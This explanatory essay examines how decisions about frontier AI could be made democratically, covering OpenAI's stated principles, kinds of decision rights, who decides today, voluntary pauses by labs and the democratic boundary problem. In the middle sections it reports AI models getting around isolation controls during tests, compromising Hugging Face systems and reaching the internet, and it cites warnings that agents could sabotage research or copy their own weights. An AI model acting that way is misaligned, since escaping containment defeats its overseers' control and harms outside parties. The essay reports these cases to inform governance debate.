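# How decisions about frontier AI could be made democratically and on equal terms

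## What the phrase says and what it leaves open

Under democratic control of frontier AI, people outside the companies that build the most capable AI systems would share power over decisions about those systems. A handful of companies now choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it, within legal limits. Because these choices affect people who have no connection with the companies, researchers, politicians and some developers have called for wider control. Some of their proposals would give the power to legislatures and licensing agencies, others to panels of citizens chosen by lottery, and others to an international body.

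On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published five principles for its work. Under the heading "Democratization", *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) commits the company to seeing that "key decisions about AI are made" through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles". In the same sentence, Altman wrote that these decisions should be "not just made by AI labs".

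It begins with a separate aim, giving everyone access to AI, which is different from giving everyone a say in decisions. Someone with a free ChatGPT account can use a model but has no part in deciding whether OpenAI trains a stronger one, and that could remain true even if every adult on earth had an account. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* makes the same distinction and notes that Altman did not offer competition among providers as the alternative to concentrated power. On that logic, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as decentralising power. The article also says it is unclear how democratic decisions would work while AI labs put millions into lobbying through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

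### From 2023 to November 2026

The commitment is older than the April post. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they wanted people everywhere to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". Bounds are the outer limits on what any system may do, and defaults are how it behaves until a user changes the settings. By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of work. They conceded that they did not "yet know how to design such a mechanism", but they planned to experiment. At about the same time, Brockman said that OpenAI was looking at Wikipedia for inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

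Three and a half years later, OpenAI was more specific about limits, but not about who would enforce them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as a shared measure. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin also reported that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs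 kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work. For example, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it pointed to advances in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*. This breadth is also a source of danger. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) singled out the most advanced general-purpose models because they can create risks related to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

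The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the frontier when better ones appear, even though its capabilities have not changed. In 2023 OpenAI instead proposed a fixed threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, below which developers would not need licences or audits. A rule with a fixed threshold covers more developers each year as the cost of building a given system falls, while a rule with a relative definition always covers roughly the same number.

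### Seven kinds of power over a decision

Having a say can mean almost anything from filling in a survey to shutting down a training run. A decision right is a power over a decision, backed by a law, contract or charter, that the holder can insist on. Decision rights come in seven forms.

| Decision right | What the holder can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Put a decision forward for others to take | A parliamentary committee tables a bill to cap the size of training runs |
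| Be consulted | Give a view before the decision | OpenAI reports consulting communities near its Stargate data centres on site design and energy sources |
| Approve | Give a consent without which nothing happens | A medicines regulator licenses a drug before anyone may sell it |
| Veto | Block a decision that others have reached | A permanent member of the UN Security Council votes down a resolution |
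| Stop | Halt something already under way | An aviation authority grounds an aircraft that airlines are already flying |
| Review | Examine a decision and the evidence behind it | An outside auditor inspects a developer's safety tests |
| Appeal | Ask another body to overturn a decision | Residents ask a court to quash a permit for a data centre |

Approval and veto powers differ when an agency fails to act. An overworked agency that does nothing blocks a release that needs its approval, but lets through a release that it can only veto. Under consultation, the original decision-maker still decides, whatever the people consulted say. Reviewers may find a serious fault but be unable to act on it unless they or somebody else can stop the project.

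For frontier AI, the power to stop means legal authority to halt or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model against the developer's will. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause the training and testing of its most capable models does not meet this definition, because the company chose to pause and can choose to resume. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, drew the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

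Measured against the table, OpenAI's oldest statement, from 2023, is in one respect its strongest. In it, OpenAI said the world would probably need an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. These powers amount to a right of review and at least part of a power to stop, but they would belong to the authority rather than the public. This is delegation, in which those who hold a right hand a decision to an agent under limits they set. It remains democratic only as long as the public can control the agent, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not say who would appoint the authority's members or who could dismiss them. The November 2026 scheme resembles an approval right,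 because a lab must show its safeguards before it passes a threshold, but the lab does not need anyone's approval to proceed.

### What makes a process democratic

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, supplied the test of a democratic process that this subject most needs. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, asked what a process for governing an association must look like if all the members are equally entitled to take part in its decisions. He arrived at five criteria:

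1. Effective participation. Before the association adopts a policy, all members have equal and effective opportunities to tell the others what they think it should be.
2. Voting equality. At the moment of decision every member can vote, and all votes count the same.
3. Enlightened understanding. Within reasonable limits of time, each member can learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
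4. Control of the agenda. The members alone decide which matters come up and how, and they can reopen anything they settled earlier.
5. Inclusion. All, or at any rate most, adult permanent residents hold the rights that the other four imply.

The word "effective" matters in the first two. Dahl described how the Roman Republic gave citizenship to conquered peoples across Italy and beyond but kept holding its assemblies in the city of Rome. Most citizens had the right to attend but could not get there. An online consultation about AI held only in English for two weeks would have a similar defect on a larger scale.

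Companies' offers most easily fail the criterion that members control the agenda, because whoever makes the offer has usually chosen the question. In its 2023 statement, for example, OpenAI wanted the world to decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but it answered the prior question, whether to build superintelligence at all, itself. It argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime. That argument may be right, but on Dahl's account it should still be put to the members, who could accept or reject it and change their minds later.

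No existing government fully meets all five criteria, and Dahl did not expect one to. He noted that people use "democracy" both for an ideal and for "an actuality that is only a partial attainment of the goal". This double use explains much of the looseness in Altman's sentence, since a body can fall far short of the ideal and still have some claim to be called democratic. Early European parliaments had such a claim, though their elected members had only a partial say in lawmaking. In Britain, by Dahl's figures, the reform of 1832 raised the electorate only from 5 percent of the population over twenty to slightly more than 7 percent.

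### Four things the sentence does not settle

Altman didn't list which decisions are "key", and OpenAI's three statements refer to different things. The 2023 statement covers the bounds and defaults of AI systems, the April 2026 one "key decisions" in general, and the November one the permissible gap between superintelligence and people. A workable definition would count a decision about frontier AI as key if its effects are large, hard to reverse or borne mainly by people outside the company. Several decisions in the April post seem to qualify. For example, Altman could imagine periods in which "we have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience", that is, give users less freedom to protect society better. The "we" there appears to be the company. He promised the public transparency about when, how and why such changes happen, which is less than a right to be consulted.

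The phrase also leaves open whose say counts. Dahl could take the members of his association as given because he had states in mind, and states have residents. Frontier AI is developed in a few countries but affects nearly all of them. OpenAI referred to people around the world in 2023 and to society in November 2026, while the April sentence is in the passive voice and mentions no people. The policy agenda is much more concrete but much narrower. In it, OpenAI asks the US Congress, which answers to American voters, for a comprehensive federal framework under which federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI also supports international standards there, with the US government in a leading role.

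"Egalitarian principles" could refer to equal votes, an equal chance of selection for a panel, equal weight for each person's interests, equal access to the technology or equal shares of the gains. A scheme can satisfy one of these while ignoring the rest. The April post deals mostly with the last two. Altman wanted to give everyone access to AI systems with a lot of computing power, and suggested that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the value, but neither proposal gives anyone a vote.

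The word "just" leaves open how much power the labs would keep. Decisions "not just made by AI labs" might be ones in which the labs no longer have the last word or, equally, ones the labs still make after hearing from other people. The policy agenda, which came out less than six weeks after the principles, gives some indication of what OpenAI had in mind for the near term. OpenAI wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable frontier models, and it supports "enforceable accountability" for developers that fail in their safety responsibilities. Evaluation is a form of review, and the agenda, which OpenAI describes as not exhaustive, contains no request for a public power to refuse a release.

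There is a fair defence of this vagueness. If OpenAI had specified the decisions, the voters and the procedure, a lab would have designed the democracy that was meant to control it, and critics would have objected with good reason. A statement of principle also needn't be as detailed as a statute. But the defence holds only if somebody else supplies the details. Until then, the labs will keep making any decisions that the law doesn't take from them.

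### Two institutions that fit the words

Suppose two countries both claim to have put Altman's sentence into practice. In one, a developer that wants to release a frontier model must first bring the plan to a citizens' assembly of 150 adults, chosen by lottery to resemble the population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make a recommendation, with one vote each. After that, the law requires only that the developer publish a reply within thirty days. The other country has no such assembly. Its elected legislature requires developers to get a licence from a public agency before releasing a frontier model, and the agency can also halt training. Legislators can dismiss the head of the agency, and people whom a release would harm can challenge the licence in court.

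A developer in each country now wants to release a model that helped novices break into hospital networks in the developer's own tests. In one country, the assembly votes 110 to 40 for a six-month delay. The developer publishes a reply explaining that a competitor is about to launch something similar, then legally releases the model. In the other country, the agency refuses the licence, and the developer cannot release the model unless a court overturns the decision or a new statute allows the release.

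Both arrangements can be called "democratic" and "egalitarian", and the lab doesn't decide entirely alone in either. The assembly even does better on some of Dahl's criteria, because its members study the question and vote on it as equals, whereas no ordinary citizen of the second country votes on the model. The public there exercises control through elections and then through officials. That control weakens if the agency grows too close to the companies it licenses, or if elections are rare. Dahl's example is representatives elected for twenty years, who would leave citizens without final control of the agenda. But the citizens of the second country hold, through their agents, the rights to approve and to stop, and some of them can appeal, while citizens of the first have only a right to be consulted. Their recommendation may well sway a developer that cares about its reputation, but it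 will probably have the least influence when the developer has the most to gain from an early release.

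## Listing the decisions and finding who makes them now

Both of those imaginary countries give the public a say when a model is released. By then the developer has already decided to train the model, has probably used it inside the company, and may have used it to help build the next one. The developer sets its own rules for most of this. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Laws in California and the European Union attach duties to some of the nine decisions below. The times are rough estimates.

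| Decision | Who decides today | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | Who bears the effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run | The developer | Mostly, by halting the run and deleting the model | Weeks or months | The developer, unless the model misbehaves in training |
| Use a model inside the company | The developer | Partly; its work may live on in later models | Days or weeks | Staff, and outsiders who don't know of it |
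| Release a model | The developer | Partly; the developer can cut off access but not repair harm already done | Weeks, under pressure from rivals | Users and anyone they affect |
| Publish the weights | The developer | No | As long as the developer likes | Anyone, anywhere |
| Set default behaviour | The developer | Yes, often within days | Days or weeks | Users and the people they deal with |
| Supply armed forces or police | The developer and the government buying | The contract, yes; deaths and wrongful arrests, no | Months, or less in a war | People whom the force targets or watches |
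| Halt after an incident | The developer's staff | Yes, by restarting; a late halt may be useless | Minutes or hours | The incident's victims |
| Site a data centre | The company, usually with local permission | Hardly, for decades | Months or years | Neighbours and electricity customers |
| Share the gains | Owners and managers; legislatures through tax | Yes, but less easily once wealth has concentrated | Years | Workers, taxpayers and shareholders |

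### Before release

OpenAI's published rules show how one company makes these decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies generally reserve the right to change such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that they usually include conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy itself. A company can therefore amend a halting condition it finds inconvenient, though doing so might hurt its reputation.

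Starting a training run may put the public at risk, although it looks like the most private of the nine decisions because the developer can stop and delete what it has made. METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that AI agents in use inside a company could sabotage research, recruit human supporters or copy their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training, when tests before release would not catch it. Labs that build models in secret would then be endangering people "without the public's knowledge or consent".

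Part of the warning came true in 2026. During cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Hugging Face was harmed by a decision about internal testing that it had no part in making.

Internal use matters most when a model helps to build its successor. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. If a model introduces a flaw into its successor's training and nobody notices, withdrawing the older model doesn't remove the flaw. OpenAI required that Astra, the model it introduced in September 2026, be tested for alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend, before staff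 used it more widely. Its legal commitments are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with Californian and European law in mind, covers models it has deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases.

### Release and afterwards

OpenAI both set the rules for releasing Astra and applied them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model met the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also chose the safeguards, and it can cut off access if they fail because the model runs on servers the company controls.

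A developer that publishes weights gives up that option, since it cannot retrieve the copies. Lehane argued that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. This is a good reason to leave most open releases alone, but it does not apply to publishing the weights of a frontier model, which is the least reversible decision in the table.

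Default behaviour is at the other extreme. A company can change how its model answers political questions one week and change it back the next, although by then millions of people may have read the answers. In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), though it could have chosen not to consult the public.

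The seller and the state both make decisions about supplying AI to armed forces. Anthropic won a US Department of Defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised to run on American classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and people abroad cannot vote for the US government. The position is usually better with police, because in a democracy most of the people a force watches can vote on who runs it.

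Staff decide what to do after an incident. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August 2026, automated monitors alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying (Fortune, 2026). The teams must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

People outside the AI companies have the most control over where data centres are built. A company usually needs planning permission and a grid connection, and in some places residents vote. But a county gets no say over what the company trains, whether it grants permission or refuses and the company builds in the next county. Governments can already tax the gains from AI. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most of any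 initial public offering on record. Members of the public can now own part of the company, but in proportion to the money they have to invest.

### Which decisions are key

We can tell whether a decision is key by asking how much harm it would do if it turned out to be wrong, whether the company could repair that harm, and who would suffer. A bad answer to any one of these questions is enough to make the decision key. But trivial effects should not count, even if they are permanent, because otherwise a developer would need outside scrutiny to delete an obsolete model. Effects that people can escape by not using the product should not count either, because otherwise every decision to raise the price of a chatbot would be key.

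The test applies to individual decisions, because each of the nine kinds includes some that are key and some that aren't. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The large run is key on this test, but most of the smaller ones probably aren't. A new default tone is not key, but a new default for answering election questions could be.

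Some will object that this covers too much. Lehane wanted federal safety rules to apply only to the few frontier labs, with obligations proportional to capabilities and risks. Someone who agrees with him could accept public control over catastrophic risks and still think it absurd to include defaults and data centres. They could argue that any public body would have more cases than it could handle, and that useful products would be delayed.

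The workload is a real problem, but calling a decision "key" means only that somebody outside the company should hold some right over it, not that it needs a referendum. A right of review may be enough for a decision with one bad answer, while a decision with three, such as publishing a frontier model's weights, calls for a right to approve or stop it. Some products will still be delayed. A legislature short of time could sensibly start with catastrophic risks, but a definition limited to those risks would leave out effects on electricity bills and jobs, which many people will notice first.

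The opposite objection, that a list of key decisions would leave out smaller ones that matter, is harder to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones can make it inevitable. These include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Nobody would have listed what they decided to do about it in May as a key decision.

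A partial remedy is to treat a decision as key if it makes a later key decision hard to refuse. Skipping a test would then count as key whenever the release depended on the result. This rule will still miss decisions whose importance shows only in hindsight. If the company alone decides which decisions are key, it also controls the agenda, which Dahl reserved for the members. Outsiders therefore need the power to call in decisions that the company has left off its list.

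### What companies decided alone in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work that they could have continued. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that one of OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company therefore also set the condition for restarting and judged for itself when it had met it.

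During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model close to release. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so people inside the company could evidently influence a release. But the company set the standard for release, and the public first heard of the delay from *The Wall Street Journal*.

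On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed from November to January the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

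Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same essay, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The gap gives a rough idea of the disadvantage of acting alone, since a company that waits three months while its rivals wait none may lose its place, but it can probably keep its place if it waits two weeks. Anthropic picked the number and holds the right to change it. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but Anthropic could as easily shorten it. Amodei called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and he wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

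These decisions deserve some credit, since each company gave up time in a race it wants to win. But nobody else can rely on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step, but he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

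OpenAI agrees in principle, saying in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone —" must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By October, its plan for pacing called for the labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives and help them coordinate. That would give governments more influence, but the labs would still make many of the decisions.

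### The argument of *Who Can Say No?*

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that frontier AI has no single centre of control. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine and warn but not stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Investors price the risk but more often reward speed. Because each company can slow only itself, all of them may go faster than any of them thinks wise.

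This is consistent with a table in which "the developer" fills most of one column, because one company can approve a particular release but nobody can stop the race as a whole. Taking the release decision away from one lab would not affect the race unless the other labs lost it too.

The paper proposes using the several partial centres that do exist. Legislatures can attach conditions to military budgets, hospitals and banks can refuse to buy, and pension funds can press the companies they own. These options are not equally democratic, because a legislature's power over a budget comes from voters, while a fund's influence depends on how much it has invested. The claim that investors will not let companies slow down may also be too strong. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced its six-week delay, although one morning's trading on such a short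 delay is weak evidence.

As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each lab to publish a governance map. It would cover three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. For each action, the map would list who can stop it, who can override the stop, and which body must be told about the override. A lab could publish this without revealing technical secrets or slowing down.

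OpenAI's 2025 framework provides part of the entry for release decisions, since it names the bodies that advise, decide and oversee. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require more than that: a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). They also found no lab that had described who outside the company can stop anything. Embedded evaluators, whom the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also favours, have access but no power to stop anything.

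The paper acknowledges that a map by itself changes nothing. Its second step is a contract that lets an independent supervisor stop the three actions. Its third is a law, because a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract. The proposed body that would judge the labs' answers is also less democratic than it might appear. It would have five to seven members, and only the other members could remove one. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

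### A register entry for a release

Alongside the map, a lab keeps a decision register, where it records each consequential decision before acting on it. Each entry shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The supervisor reads the full register, and the public reads a summary. The lab may withhold details if it states why and for how long, but it may not hide that the entry exists.

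The worked example below is invented because the paper does not include one. It concerns the model from the earlier story, which helped novices break into hospital networks. The developer's outside evaluators can read the full record but cannot stop a release. The last row, on rights held outside the company, is an addition to the paper's five parts.

| Part | Full record | Public summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
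| Evidence | The developer's security team gave 120 novices a copy of a hospital network to attack. Of 40 without the model, 2 got in; of 40 with it, 14; of 40 with the model and its safeguards, 5. Building the model took 140 days. The evaluators had 12 days and did not finish testing long-running agents. | The model helps novices attack hospital networks. Safeguards remove most of that help. Outside checks were incomplete after 12 days. |
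| Challenge | On 24 February a security researcher, whose pay does not depend on the launch, asked for a six-week delay so that hospitals could fix known flaws. The record gives her name. | One employee asked for a six-week delay before the decision. Name withheld to protect the employee. |
| Decision | On 3 March Helen Marsh, chief product officer, approved release for 17 March and rejected the longer delay. Her written reasons: a rival will launch a similar model this month, and the remaining risk is small. Hospitals get early access for two weeks. | Helen Marsh approved the release on 3 March and overrode the request, citing a rival's launch and a small remaining risk. Hospitals get two weeks' early access. |
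| Stopping and undoing | The head of security can cut off all access. In a test on 1 March, which the evaluators watched, this took 38 minutes. Nobody can undo a break-in or recover stolen records. The weights stay private. | The company can withdraw the model in under an hour. It cannot reverse harm already done. |
| Afterwards | On day 19 an attacker used the model to enter a clinic's network and copied 6,000 patient records. The developer closed the account and told the clinic that day. | An attacker used the model to steal 6,000 patient records from a clinic. A public review will follow. |
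| Rights held outside the company | Evaluators: review. Hospitals: none; early access was the developer's choice. Patients: none. | The same. |

A critic can see from the entry that Marsh released the model before the outside checks were complete, and that she gave a competitor's timetable as a reason. The earlier decisions that led to the release need their own entries, especially the one that gave the evaluators 12 days. The timing of each record also matters. If the developer had logged the researcher's objection after 3 March, the record would show that somebody disagreed, but not that the objection could have changed anything.

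A serious harm such as the theft would trigger the public review, which under the paper's rules judges the decision rather than its outcome. The reviewers would ask whether Marsh had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. On this record, she might well pass. The 6,000 patients could read the summary, but they would have no vote in the review and no right to appeal the release.

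## Settling who has a say

The 6,000 patients in that example seem to deserve some say over the release. But nobody could have named them when Marsh approved it on 3 March, because anyone with medical records on a networked computer was a possible victim. And if the developer is in California and the clinic is in Kenya, none of the patients can vote for the legislators who write the developer's rules.

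A vote would not settle whom to include, because somebody must first decide who may take part in it. If they decide that by vote too, the same problem recurs endlessly. The American political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem and concluded that it "cannot be decided democratically" (quoted in Abizadeh 2008, *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*).

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 shows how sincere democrats can disagree about who should have a say. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that an old-style unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have thought either boundary rigged.

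Arrhenius thinks the regress is less damaging than it looks. It arises only if a vote has to settle who may vote, and he sees no reason why it should, since we can compare principles of inclusion by argument, as we do other moral principles. If every boundary needed prior democratic approval, nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a dictatorship. This seems right, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over which principle is best.

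### Everyone whom a decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin took this idea especially far in a 2007 argument. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out its steps.

If only the people whose situation a decision actually changes could vote on it, nobody would know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Suppose a regulator can either allow a release, which would harm hospital patients, or delay it, which would cost small firms money. Allowing it would change only the patients' situation, and delaying it would change only the firms'. Goodin therefore counted everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the money and time that a decision uses up could always have gone to something else, so almost everybody has a possible interest in almost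 every decision. Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly every person on earth would have "a vote on virtually everything". He admitted that this was impractical and wanted arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

Lagerspetz objects that theorists wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading it draws none. Nor can we use it to identify the closest alternative to including everyone. If all of humanity can't vote on a model release, it doesn't follow that the United States should decide rather than California.

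Arrhenius avoids Goodin's conclusion by considering only the options that are available. On his account, a decision affects you if some of those options would leave you better off than others, and the less likely it is to affect you, the less influence you should have. He argues that the vast majority of people would then have little or no influence over most decisions. This works well for a bus route in Stockholm but less well for a frontier model, where the available options may give billions of people a small stake. Each person would then have less say, but the electorate would still be enormous.

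Goodin has since described something closer to a workable institution, in a chapter of *Empowering Affected Interests*, edited by Fung and Gray (2024). He argues that voting with our neighbours made sense when we dealt with them more often, more deeply and on more matters than with anyone else. Now that people far away can affect us just as much, he would add a higher tier of government with powers limited to cross-border matters. Everyone affected from outside their own borders would vote for its representatives. In *Global democracy* (2010), he replied to those who call global voting unrealistic that mass voting rights came late within states too.

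### Everyone whom the rules bind

Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, relies on a narrower idea, the all-subjected principle, under which everyone bound by a decision's rules should have a say in it. He applied it to immigration:

1. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, and so always invades that person's independence, even if it leaves plenty of good options.
2. A democracy may therefore coerce people only if they have a real opportunity to take part, as free and equal persons, in deciding how it does so. A justification that they would accept if asked is not enough.
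3. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
4. Foreigners are therefore owed a part in deciding how a state controls its borders.

The third premise is the most contested. The Oxford political theorist David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that a border prevents people from doing one particular thing, which need not undermine their autonomy. The second premise also has critics. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits it to people who are subject to a state involuntarily and indefinitely.

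Most supporters of the principle want something more conventional, close to one vote for every adult who lives under a government's laws. Even this may include more people than they expect. States now claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism or counterfeiting committed abroad, so, as Goodin points out, almost everyone is formally subject to the laws of many states. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, answers that only laws that actually shape a person's life should count.

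The principle's main weakness is that it leaves out people who are harmed by a decision but not bound by it. Arrhenius imagines Americans voting to test nuclear weapons next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout only into Mexico. He aimed the example at people who think state borders settle who has a say, but it also counts against this principle, because fallout can kill Mexicans without requiring them to obey anything. The patients in Kenya are in the same position. Releasing a model coerces nobody, and the law that permits or forbids the release, which does coerce, binds the developer far more than any patient.

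Miller replies that people with interests at stake are generally owed due consideration, not a part in the decision. Job candidates have a strong interest in an appointment, but nobody puts them on the selection committee. And when a state oversteps, we can limit what it may decide instead of giving more people a vote. On that view the nuclear test is wrong whoever votes for it. But a rule against harming outsiders is easier to apply to fallout, which is certain to land on somebody, than to a model that might help a thief. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, draw the opposite lesson, that the all-subjected principle needs to be supplemented by the all-affected principle.

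### Members of an existing state

Miller argues that for a democracy to work, its members should have an equal chance to influence decisions. The losers of a single vote usually have no influence on its outcome, so equality requires a stable group that makes many decisions over time, giving people who lose one vote a chance to win others. Members' interests must also be intertwined, or the same majority will win every time. They also need enough solidarity to obey laws they voted against and to avoid imposing laws that others can't accept. Miller concludes that existing states are the most likely to meet these conditions, even though their borders are accidents of history. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that states establish clear links between representatives and the people they represent.

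If Americans alone decide on American models that are sold worldwide, most users have no say, and neither do bystanders like the patients. Miller doubts that adding them to the electorate would necessarily help, since a minority can be outvoted every time and the majority may harden against it. He would rather ask whether the decision should be made at a different level, and he thinks rules that states negotiate can be legitimate without direct democratic control. This is a reasonable answer for people whose governments can bargain, but a country that accounts for a tiny share of a developer's sales has little to bargain with.

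The developer can't fill the gap by speaking for its users abroad either. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that the people whom AI affects should together decide the goals of AI governance. Companies may make that governance more transparent, but they can't decide on other people's behalf, because nobody has authorised them to.

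The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because people can have a say without having a vote. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, mocked the all-affected principle by imagining that four men propose to one woman and all five vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius agrees that they shouldn't vote, but still gives each of them a say, with a veto for the woman and a right to send poems for the suitors. Lagerspetz rejects the principle as a basis for equal votes, but still thinks that people whose lives are significantly affected have a right to be heard. That might include consultation, a complaint, a lawsuit or an appeal. So even on Lagerspetz's view, the patients in Kenya should probably have had more than a summary to read.

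### Weighting a say by what is at stake

If everyone affected gets an equal vote, people with much to lose can be outvoted by people with almost nothing at stake. Goodin once argued that this is harmless, because voters with no interest in a matter would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic, since people also vote out of prejudice, mistaken beliefs about their interests, and dislike of how others live.

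The obvious remedy is a weighted vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Arrhenius quotes, hold that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) would weight each person's vote by how much the particular decision affects her, whatever her weight in other decisions.

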